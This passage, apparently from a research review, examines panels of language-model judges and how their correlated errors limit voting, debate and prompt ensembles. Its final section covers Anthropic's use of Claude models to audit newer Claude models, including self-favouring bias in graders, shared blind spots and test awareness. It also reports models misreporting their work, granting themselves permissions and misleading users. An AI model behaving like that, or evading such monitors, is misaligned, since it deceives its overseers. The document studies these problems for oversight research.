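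The results don't support Kohli's general conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from them. On SNLI, giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2% and closed almost half of the gap. Weighting judges by accuracy couldn't come close to this because it produces almost equal weights. On MNLI, where the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, the best judge's vote would count only about 11% more than the worst one's. The 11% limit therefore applies only to the methods Kohli tested.

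### The panel against its best member

The best single judge came within 0.2 points of the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. But a developer can't know which judge is best without reference labels, as Kohli acknowledges. The best judge was Qwen3 32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A developer who picked Claude for MNLI would have got 68.3% accuracy, 3.7 points below the panel.

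For a developer without labels, the average judge is a fairer comparison. The error rates that Kohli reports give the nine judges an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was about 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. The panel helped, but much less than nine independent judges would have.

Panels are most clearly less accurate than their best member when the members differ a lot in ability. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed every group of three from 15 models and had each group answer questions by majority vote. On average, the vote was less accurate than the group's best model by 2 points on a mix of easier benchmarks and by 10 points on the harder MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

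A panel can outperform its best judge even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 judge configurations had only 2.6 effective votes by Kohli's formula but still outperformed every member. Family mattered more than in Kohli's test, with average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

### Shared errors or a shared reading?

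Kohli's reference labels are majority opinions, and people disagree about many of the items. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most contested third of the sample. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer to those 51 items. In some cases, the models may share a defensible reading that only a minority of people hold.

The models also tended to favor "contradiction." On 26 of the 51 items, the panel chose it where people preferred another label, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the full sample. The models may call two sentences contradictory on less evidence than people do.

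Disagreement among people can't explain all of the correlation, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a vote among 100 people, it had 1.99. If a developer uses a panel to stand in for human raters, a defensible reading that most people reject is still an error.

### The same wrong answer across 350 models

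Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in a much larger group of models. Instead of asking whether two models fail on the same questions, they asked how often the models give the same wrong answer when both fail. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
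|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat more surprising than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even two strangers might choose the same one. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. Accurate models also agreed on more errors than weak ones did, even after the researchers adjusted for shared developer and architecture.

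A faulty answer key could contribute to this pattern. When the key is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the analysis will count their agreement as a shared mistake. If faulty keys don't explain the pattern, it is a problem for panels, because developers want to fill them with the most accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading another's. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly. If both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks 9 wrong answers as correct. It also marks as wrong the 5 correct answers that the weaker model gave where the judge was wrong, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. In the real data, judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same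 developer, and underrated stronger ones.

This simulates a judge that marks answers only by whether they match its own. A real judge also reads the explanation and might change its mind, but the result shows how shared errors can raise a model's score even if the judge doesn't prefer any author.

### What the average correlation leaves out

Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models in a panel fail at once. To illustrate, the two invented panels below each have three judges, who give yes/no verdicts on 100 items. In both, every judge is wrong on 30 items and every pair is wrong together on 17, so the average correlation is 0.38 and the effective number of votes is 1.7.

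| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 17 | 4 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 39 |
| Exactly one wrong | 39 | 0 |
| All three right | 44 | 57 |
| Majority right | 83 | 57 |

Panel X's majority is much more accurate than Panel Y's, because X's members either fail together or fail alone, and a lone failure doesn't change the result. Panel Y's majority is less accurate than any of its members, but Y is more accurate than X when unanimous. Each panel is unanimous on 61 items, of which X gets 17 wrong (28%) and Y gets 4 wrong (7%). A developer therefore has to measure majority accuracy and unanimous accuracy directly instead of inferring them from the effective number.

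Real models fail together more often than you would expect from their pairwise correlations. Chen gave 67 models 330 maths problems from MATH-500, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the difference is uncertain.

### What a unanimous verdict shows

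If judges are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that a unanimous panel of k judges is right is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that a unanimous panel is right, for questions with two possible answers and judges who err independently. If each judge is right 70% of the time, that probability is 92.7% for a panel of three and 99.95% for a panel of nine. But nine such judges would all agree on only about 4% of items.

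Kohli's nine judges had a similar average accuracy on MNLI and were unanimous on 32% of items. Frequent agreement can be a sign of shared errors, but Sasahara and colleagues caution that it can also come from easy questions. Here it came from both. The unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge dissented, so unanimity was a useful signal. But the 9.1% error rate was far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

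The reliability of agreement varies enormously with the questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different families solve the same problems separately. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from one small model, Qwen3 8B:

| Who agreed | Questions | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Four models (Liu) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | 99.5% |
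| Four models (Liu) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 76.9% |
| Four models (Liu) | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70.2% |
| One model, eight times (Wang and colleagues) | Medical exams (MedQA) | 86.6% |
| One model, eight times (Wang and colleagues) | Expert-level medicine (MedXpertQA) | 21.0% |

Liu's MMLU-Pro figure may be too low. The panel's majority was right on only 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but Chen measured 85% for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a smaller sample of the same benchmark. The difference is large enough to suggest a problem with how Liu ran the models or marked their answers.

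Part of the variation comes from the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose two judges pass every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, and their errors on the wrong answers have a correlation of 0.391. Both will pass 17.2% of the wrong answers. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, 96% of those that both judges pass will be right, but if 80 are wrong, only 59% will be. A developer who finds unanimous verdicts reliable on easy material therefore can't assume they will be reliable on hard material.

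The number of possible answers also matters. Liu's method works well on maths because different mistakes usually lead to different answers. A pass/fail verdict has only one wrong option, so judges who are wrong for different reasons still give the same verdict. High agreement among models that solve a problem is therefore better evidence of correctness than equally high agreement among judges who only pass or fail someone else's solution.

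Agreement among repeated answers from one model is weaker evidence still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent but slightly more accurate. A smaller test with Claude models suggested that models from different developers share some confident errors, so adding a second company's model wouldn't necessarily expose them.

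Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a second model family helps when two models judge whether claims are true. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is so small because much of the overlap comes from the first term in the formula for two judges, the product of their error rates, which doesn't depend on how correlated their errors are.

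One test can help reveal a false consensus without reference labels. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, then had the model read it and answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The test therefore helps tell the two apart, but most wrong answers stayed the same.

Gorbett and colleagues instead present a claim and its opposite separately. In the paracetamol example, a developer could ask whether 6 g a day is within the safe limit, then whether it is above the limit. If two judges say yes to both questions, they are certainly both wrong about one of them. But if both judges have mistakenly learned that the limit is 6 g, they will say yes to the first question and no to the second, and the test will not detect their shared error.

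## Which kinds of ensemble help?

Voting can cancel only errors that differ between votes, so what a developer varies matters more than the number of votes. A developer can run one judge several times, give it different prompts, use different models that vote separately, or have the models discuss before they vote.

### Asking the same judge again

In the simplest ensemble, the model that wrote an answer judges it several times and a program averages the scores. Part of the judge's error is the same on every run. It includes any general leniency towards the model's own work, as well as mistakes about that particular answer. The rest is random and changes from run to run. If each part has a variance of 1, then for n runs:

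variance of the average's error = 1 + 1/n

The variance is 2 for one run and 1.1 for the average of ten, but averaging more runs can't reduce it below 1. Asking again therefore makes the verdict more consistent but doesn't remove the bias. If the model wrongly learned that the daily limit for paracetamol is 6 g, it will probably accept an answer of 6 g in all ten runs.

The correlation between the errors of two runs, 0.5 in this example, shows how much of the error repeats. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. For judges from the Qwen3 family it was between 0.94 and 0.97, so repeating the judgement could correct almost none of the error. Five runs of Qwen3 1.7B combined were right on 48.2% of the pairs, compared with 46.3% for one run, a difference of about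 eight pairs. The correlation was lower for MiniMax judges, at 0.66 to 0.71.

These correlations also predicted a vote's accuracy. On LLMBar, a forecast that assumed independent runs was typically off by about 8 percentage points, while one that used the measured correlation was off by less than 1.

Newer judges still vary between runs. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items. Further runs would mainly help with items like the 11 on which the two runs disagreed.

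### When one rejection should be enough

Even when errors are random, a majority vote can be the wrong way to combine them. Suppose a judge detects the dangerous dose on only 30% of its runs. A majority of five runs would reject the answer 16% of the time, less often than a single run. If one rejection in five runs is enough to reject the answer, the judge catches the error 83% of the time. But this rule also causes more false alarms. A judge that randomly rejects 5% of correct answers on each run would reject 23% of them over five runs.

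Pooling the findings of separate runs is more useful when the judge has to search a long text for mistakes, because each run may miss different ones. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Jury* on 200 solutions to advanced maths problems. People had marked the faulty steps in these solutions. Three copies of GPT-oss-120B each listed the faults they found, with the step number and a quotation as evidence. In one version, a further model call checked the lists against the solution, merged them and filled any gaps.

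The score, from 0 to 100, rewards finding faulty steps and leaving sound ones alone. A single copy of GPT-oss-120B scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the three copies combined beat those models by up to 12 points and cost 8% as much to run as Opus. Opus missed more than a third of the faulty steps, which suggests that a second or third search could find many more.

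That comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9 alone, about ten points above Opus. The final call is also another chance to check the solution, so the gain doesn't come only from combining three judgements. If all three copies make the same mistake about a theorem, none of them will list the resulting fault.

### Giving one model different prompts

A judge may know how to assess a quality but fail to consider it. Running the same prompt again won't reliably fix this, but a prompt that names the quality might. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge*, developed a way to find such missing dimensions from a judge's past mistakes:

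1. GPT-4o compared 500 pairs of answers and disagreed with the human label on 92 of them.
2. For each of these failures, GPT-4o proposed a new dimension with scoring instructions. If adding the dimension to the prompt corrected the verdict, the researchers kept it. If not, GPT-4o could try again, up to ten times in all.
3. This produced 88 dimensions. The researchers removed those that gave both answers in a pair similar scores, which left 40.
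4. They tested the 40 on all the failures and kept the 16 that corrected the most.

At least one of the final 16 dimensions corrected 78 of the 92 failures. The other 14 mistakes survived every prompt.

To judge a new pair, the model first gives an ordinary verdict, then compares the pair separately on each dimension. The 16 votes override the first verdict only if the winning side leads by more than four, which means at least 11 votes to 5. The researchers set this threshold using another 200 labelled pairs.

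On RewardBench, the method raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 87.2% to 90.5%, while an ordinary majority vote with 16 judgements reached only 87.4%. The dimensions came from a different dataset, so the gain doesn't come only from fitting them to the benchmark. They also raised the agreement of other judges, from 83.3% to 86.8% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 79.0% to 81.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

The threshold was essential. When the new dimensions decided every case, GPT-4o's agreement fell to 86.8%, below its score with no ensemble at all. Results on two parts of the benchmark show why:

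| | First verdict only | New dimensions always decide | New dimensions need a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 71.6% | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.6% | 77.2% | 92.8% |

The extra dimensions helped where GPT-4o often missed something, but they overturned many correct verdicts where it was already accurate. The threshold prevented most of these errors.

This kind of ensemble can correct errors of attention, such as rewarding a friendly tone in an answer that ignored an instruction. It is less likely to supply missing knowledge. A prompt about medication safety might make a judge check the 6 g limit, but a judge that has learned the wrong limit would still approve the answer. Li and colleagues removed the maths and coding questions from the benchmark, so their results don't show how well the method works on problem-solving. They also didn't measure self-preference. Because one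 model produces all the votes, a bias toward its own style could affect every one.

### Different models voting separately

Using several models can cancel mistakes and preferences that only one of them has. The best-known early test is by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On factual questions, each judge saw a correct reference answer and decided whether the answer under test contained it. The table shows agreement with human verdicts on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa:

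| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 and cost about an eighth to a seventh as much. But Haiku alone had an average kappa of 0.839, close to the panel's 0.845. Much of the improvement therefore came from replacing GPT-4, which did unusually badly on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was checking answers against its own knowledge instead of the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, about as high as GPT-3.5's.

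The panel did better on another test, which compared judges' rankings of chatbots with human voters' ranking. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the voters', compared with 0.883 for its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

The panel also reduced self-preference. On one set of harder questions, each model's accuracy looked most inflated when the model judged itself. On another set, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 as judge. Averaging reduces a preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives its own work a 9-point bonus and the other two are neutral, the average still includes a 3-point bonus. Pombal and colleagues' committee of judges from five model families likewise reduced GPT-5's advantage without eliminating it.

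Newer comparisons with the best single judge are less encouraging. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested all ten groups of three that could be formed from five of the best small judges, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The judges checked answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions against a reference. The best group was right 89.61% of the time, and the best judge alone 89.55%. The worst group scored 88.82%, so a developer who chose it would run three models instead of one and get less accurate verdicts.

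### Wrong in the same places

Rao and Callison-Burch tested current judges on nine sets of material with human labels, from chemistry answers to learner essays and chatbot replies. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev. Jev is a different kind of system, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The researchers took the majority verdict of the three language models on yes/no criteria and their median score on graded ones, then compared this jury with the most accurate of the four judges:

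| Material | Most accurate judge | Jury minus that judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | Gemini, 29.9% | −12.8 |
| Assistant replies | Gemini, 54.4% | −8.0 |
| Chemistry answers | Jev, 81.0% | −2.8 |
| Medical chat | Gemini, 79.6% | −2.2 |
| Chat based on given facts | Gemini, 70.9% | 0.0 |

The jury didn't beat the best judge on any of the nine sets, and it did significantly worse on the first three in the table. Adding Jev as a fourth juror never helped significantly, and neither did having the judges read a whole checklist at once, having them reason for longer, or replacing them with more expensive models from the same makers.

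The comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one using the same labels. The jury was about 2 points more accurate than the average of the three language models on medical chat and half a point more accurate on chemistry answers, but no more accurate on assistant replies and about 2.5 points less accurate on the essays.

The essays show how a vote can fail. In the human labels, 36% of the scores were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for any of the language models. Taking the median removes one unusually harsh score, but it can't correct harshness that all the judges share. Gemini was the least inaccurate of the three, but the other two outvoted it.

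Jev works differently from the language models but made similar errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of the seven sets with graded scores, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these items may be matters of opinion, because the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several raters. But in a separate sample of 12 confident errors on medical chat, the doctors were unanimous on 11, and the language models still repeated Jev's error in 32 of their 36 verdicts.

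At least one of these tasks, essay scoring, has a judge that errs differently. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, got 47% of the essay scores right, far more than any of the language models. But the three-model jury did not help identify those correct scores, and a developer would need labels to know that Decider, the outlier, was the one to trust.

### Judges that discuss before voting

Discussion could correct an error that voting can't. If one judge correctly states that the limit is 4 g, a good argument could change the majority's verdict. But a confident wrong judge can also sway the others, and then their votes are no longer independent.

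Srun, Rastin and colleagues (2026), in *MILE-RefHumEval*, compared the two methods using the same seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4. The models chose the better of two answers to 80 open-ended questions. In one version, they voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In the other, they spoke in turn, and the researchers tried six speaking orders:

| Method | Agreement with human verdicts | Calls to a model |
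|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | 63.75% | 560 |
| Discussion, best order | 61.25% | 1,760 |
| Discussion, worst order | 53.75% | 1,760 |

All six discussions did worse than separate voting and used about three times as many calls. The best one, in which GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, was only two verdicts behind on 80 questions, so the variation between speaking orders is better evidence against discussion than this gap. Srun and colleagues attribute the variation to the influence of early speakers on later ones.

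The separate votes did improve accuracy, from an average of 54.8% for individual models to 60.0% for groups of four and 63.75% for all seven. Seven different models may not be necessary, though. ChatEval, an older system in which one model plays several roles that talk to each other, also reached 63.75% with GPT-4.1 mini, using 880 calls. The other six models scored between 45.0% and 62.5% in ChatEval, so a developer would have had to know to choose GPT-4.1 mini.

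*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) shows in a controlled test how shared messages can make a majority vote unreliable. Six open models judged harmless items after reading comments from six invented peers. The majority wrongly flagged 43% of the items as unsafe when the peers abstained, and every item when the peers all called it unsafe. The average model's false-alarm rate rose from 56.5% to 87.5% between the two conditions, and when errors are that common, a majority vote is almost certain to be wrong.

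Real discussions can also undo correct judgements. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges first followed a debate, then deliberated in groups of one person and two models. The researchers had set up one model in each group to start from well-grounded views and the other from erroneous ones. The models with well-grounded views were right 98.8% of the time after the debate, up from 83.7% before it. Deliberation then lowered this to 88.4%, with about ten times as many switches to the wrong answer as to the right one. The models' confidence stayed high throughout, so it did not indicate that their answers had become less accurate.

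Laddha and colleagues also had groups of three judges criticise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, and no group beat its strongest member. The closest group came within 0.7 points of that member, while the best group of different models fell 3.3 points short. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss. Their debates and separate votes used different groups of models, so the results don't directly compare debate with voting.

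When a weak judge debates a strong one, the weak judge may improve a lot while the pair does no better than the strong judge alone. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% on LLMBar after a debate, 24 points more than in their first round, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The 24-point gain is uncertain because the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't count how often this happened.

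Discussion may help more when judges can point to evidence. In the second version of the Reasoning Jury, each of the three copies listed the faults it found in a maths solution, then they argued over specific steps. A moderator chose who spoke next but couldn't see the problem or the solution, so that its own opinion wouldn't influence the result. This version also beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini working alone. It cost 15.6% as much as Opus, and about twice as much as merging the lists without discussion.

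Much of the improvement credited to discussion may come from having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the two effects on question answering and found that majority voting alone produced most of the improvement. Across its benchmarks, voting without discussion raised Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%. A developer trying discussion can measure its effect by recording each judge's separate verdict first.

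### Estimating what the judges' errors share

Another approach leaves the judges as they are and changes how a program combines their scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, start from the idea that judges agree for two reasons: they respond to the quality of an answer, and they share tastes that have little to do with quality, such as a liking for length. In simplified form:

judge's score = a × quality + b × shared taste + random error

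Judges can have different biases. Suppose two judges add 2 points to long answers and a third adds none. A plain average gives long answers a bonus of about 1.3 points. But the first two judges' scores will rise together on long answers while the third's don't, and this pattern can reveal their shared preference for long answers without reference labels.

For numerical scores, CARE uses the pattern as follows:

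1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores vary together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Divide these relationships into links between particular pairs of judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Assume that the factor behind the most shared variation is quality, and treat the others as shared tastes.
4. Combine the scores, giving more weight to judges that follow the quality factor closely.

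A second version, for yes/no verdicts and pairwise comparisons, sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors seem independent. It then uses agreement across all three groups to separate quality from preferences the judges share.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small open judges on 12 datasets. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE had the lowest error of the methods tested, on average 12.75% below majority voting and 17.37% below plain averaging. Its largest improvement over majority voting, 26.8%, came from a dataset where plain averaging was already much better than voting, and CARE's error there was only about 9% lower than averaging's.

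The second version beat majority voting on all six of the other datasets. The largest gain was on summaries, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 81.4%. The first version was less reliable. On one set of human preferences it scored 54.3%, below both majority voting (62.6%) and the second version (69.5%).

CARE also prevented some errors in which several judges pass the same wrong answer. When a wrong answer included the phrase "Thought process:" to fool the judges, majority voting passed it 67.4% of the time and CARE never did. When the word was "Solution", the rate fell only from 55.8% with majority voting to 37.1% with CARE.

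The third step is the weak point. If the judges' preference for long answers produces more shared variation than quality does, CARE will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor is which. Even then, the method can't detect an error that affects the scores in the same way as quality. If every judge has learned that 6 g is a safe dose, they will all rate the dangerous answer as highly as a good one.

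### Matching the ensemble to the error

The methods differ as much in what they need as in what they can correct:

| Method | Error it can reduce | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Slips that change from run to run | One call per run | Five runs added 1.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B (Yang and colleagues); pooling the faults found by three copies worked much better (Wang and colleagues) |
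| Different prompts | Qualities the judge overlooked | 17 calls per pair, plus 700 labelled pairs to set up | 87.2% to 90.5% on RewardBench (Li and colleagues) |
| Different models, separate votes | Mistakes and preferences of one model | One call per model, though three small models can cost less than one large one | Beat GPT-4 in 2024 (Verga and colleagues); no reliable gain over the best judge in 2026 (Rao and Callison-Burch) |
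| Discussion | Mistakes that another judge can explain | About three times the calls of separate voting | Worse than separate votes in all six speaking orders (Srun and colleagues) |
| CARE | Tastes that judges share to different degrees | No extra calls, but a large panel and many scored items | Lower error than voting or averaging on six scoring datasets (Zhao and colleagues) |

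## What happens when developers use a model family to assess itself for safety?

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it will lie to users, help them commit crimes or take actions nobody approved. Such behaviour can be rare, so finding it may take thousands of test conversations, more than staff have time to read. Anthropic has its Claude models do much of the reading, and documents this in its system cards, the long testing reports it publishes with new models.

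### Claude tests Claude

The broadest of these tests is an automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes three steps:

1. Staff supply about 1,300 short descriptions of situations, most of them handwritten. Some give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and others involve ordinary use.
2. An investigator model acts out each situation with the model under test. It can play the user, invent the results of tools, and return to an earlier point to try something else.
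3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or refusing a harmless request.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a larger version of the same audit. Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards.

| | Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|
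| Sessions per model | 2,600 | About 4,100 |
| Investigators | Mythos Preview and a helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Judges | The same two models | Mythos 5 |
| Reviewer of the written assessment | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

A helpful-only model lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so it can play a malicious user more convincingly. The September audit produced several dozen scores per session, or roughly 100,000 or more for each model, and people could check only a small fraction of them.

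Mostly, an older Claude model judges a newer one, which isn't self-feedback in the strict sense. But the audits also cover older models for comparison, so a judge grades some of its own transcripts too. In September, Mythos 5 scored its own behaviour as worse overall than that of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Any bias towards itself was too weak to put it first, but a mild one could still have narrowed the gap.

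Automated classifiers also screened Mythos 5.1's behaviour during training. On a set of tasks shared with earlier models, one classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes because the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. Anthropic built this classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true share is probably higher.

### Does a Claude judge go easier on Claude?

Anthropic has tested whether its models favour their own family when they act as judges. Its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview explains that a judge might score the model under test too generously, intentionally or by accident, if it recognises that model as itself or a close relative.

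For the test, a small model acted as an agent in made-up tasks. In some transcripts it did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. Each grader then scored how safely the agent had behaved. The prompt named the author as either Claude or another leading model, and the researchers compared the scores:

bias = average score with the "Claude" label − average score with the other label

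Both averages cover the same transcripts, so differences in quality cancel out. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when reminded in the prompt that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 favoured them in three of the four versions of the test. The bias was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

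In September, Anthropic repeated the test with transcripts that all showed unacceptable behaviour. Mythos 5.1 scored them 0.1 points higher when they were labelled as Claude's. Anthropic describes this as a low but clear bias, and the first in any of its models since Opus 4.7. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 was one of the two judges in the Opus 4.8 audit in May, so that audit may have had a slightly lenient judge. Mythos 5, the judge in September, had shown no clear bias.

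These effects are small, even compared with the one that Chae and colleagues found when they labelled story ideas. But a small average can include a few large errors. A bias of 0.1 could mean that the judge adds 0.1 points to every transcript's score, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that the judge adds 5 points to one transcript in 50 and nothing to the rest. That transcript might contain the behaviour the audit was meant to find.

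A bias that favours all Claude models equally cancels out when Anthropic compares them with each other, which it considers the main use of the audit scores. The bias would still affect comparisons with other companies' models. It would also matter to anyone who treated a low score for misaligned behaviour as proof that a model is safe.

### What changing the label can't detect

The label test measures only one possible cause of self-preference. In April, Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not one of the graders, so the graders couldn't recognise their own writing. This isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't show whether a judge favours text in its own style when the text is unlabelled. In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, judges did favour their own unlabelled work.

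The transcripts came from what Anthropic calls a "Haiku-class" model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the transcripts may have come from the same model family as the graders. If the graders favored that family's style, they would have given higher scores under both labels, and the measured bias would still have been zero.

Shared blind spots cancel out in the same way. Suppose an agent gives itself permissions it shouldn't have and deserves a safety score of 2 out of 10. One judge detects the problem and gives 2.1 under the Claude label and 2.0 under the other. A second judge misses it and gives 9 under both labels. The second judge has no measured bias, but its audit scores would be far less accurate.

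In another test, Anthropic measured how well its models follow the constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended values and behaviour. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 scored about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 dimensions, from −3 to +3. Mythos Preview beat the earlier Claude models on 8 dimensions and roughly tied with the best of them on the rest. Anthropic warns that a model may score well simply because it reasons like its grader. It doubts that the grader's biases had a large effect, citing its earlier label test.

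The label test can't support that conclusion, because it changed the author's name but not the author's reasoning. The results are better evidence, because Opus 4.6 was one of the models compared and should have resembled its own helpful-only version more closely than Mythos Preview did. If resemblance had determined the scores, Opus 4.6 should have won.

The same argument applies to the May results, in which Opus 4.7 was the grader and Opus 4.8 came first or roughly tied for first on all 15 dimensions. But every model in both comparisons was a Claude model, so neither result rules out a grader bias towards the whole family.

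### When related judges agree

In the May audit, the two investigator models' results generally agreed. Anthropic adds that switching investigators never reversed a significant difference between two audited models. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the quirks of a single investigator, but weaker evidence that they are right, because related models can make the same mistake.

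Garg raises this problem for AI oversight in general, because a monitor that shares a base model with the system it checks may also share its values and blind spots. Anthropic also trains its models towards the values in its constitution, so the judge and the model under test have probably learned similar ideas of good behaviour. If both learned the same misreading of a passage, the judge may approve behaviour based on that mistake. Anthropic reduces this risk in its constitution test by giving the grader the relevant text to check against.

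A related judge may also have an advantage. Garg cites research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. A judge from the same family might likewise be better at working out what the model under test was trying to do. The judge that best understands the model could then also be the most likely to share its blind spots, and the label test measures neither effect.

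The choice of investigator matters too, because a judge can score only the behaviour that the investigator brings out. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its September audit, including very long tasks, groups of cooperating models and languages other than English. All seven concern which situations the audit covers or how realistic they are, and none concerns the judge, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

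Unrealistic tests are a serious problem because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily tell fully simulated sessions from real ones, probably because of subtle clues in text written by language models. Even a perfectly accurate judge would then be scoring behaviour that might not occur in real use.

The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. An investigator with access to readings of the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored them. The judge concluded that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little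 or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or whether it makes the behaviour look better or worse. The 43% figure also depends on how accurately the judge interprets the readings.

### Claude reviews the written assessment

Anthropic also asks a Claude model whether the alignment section of a system card, which covers the model's unwanted behaviour, is fair. In May, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal chat channels. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns, and asked for a short opinion to publish.

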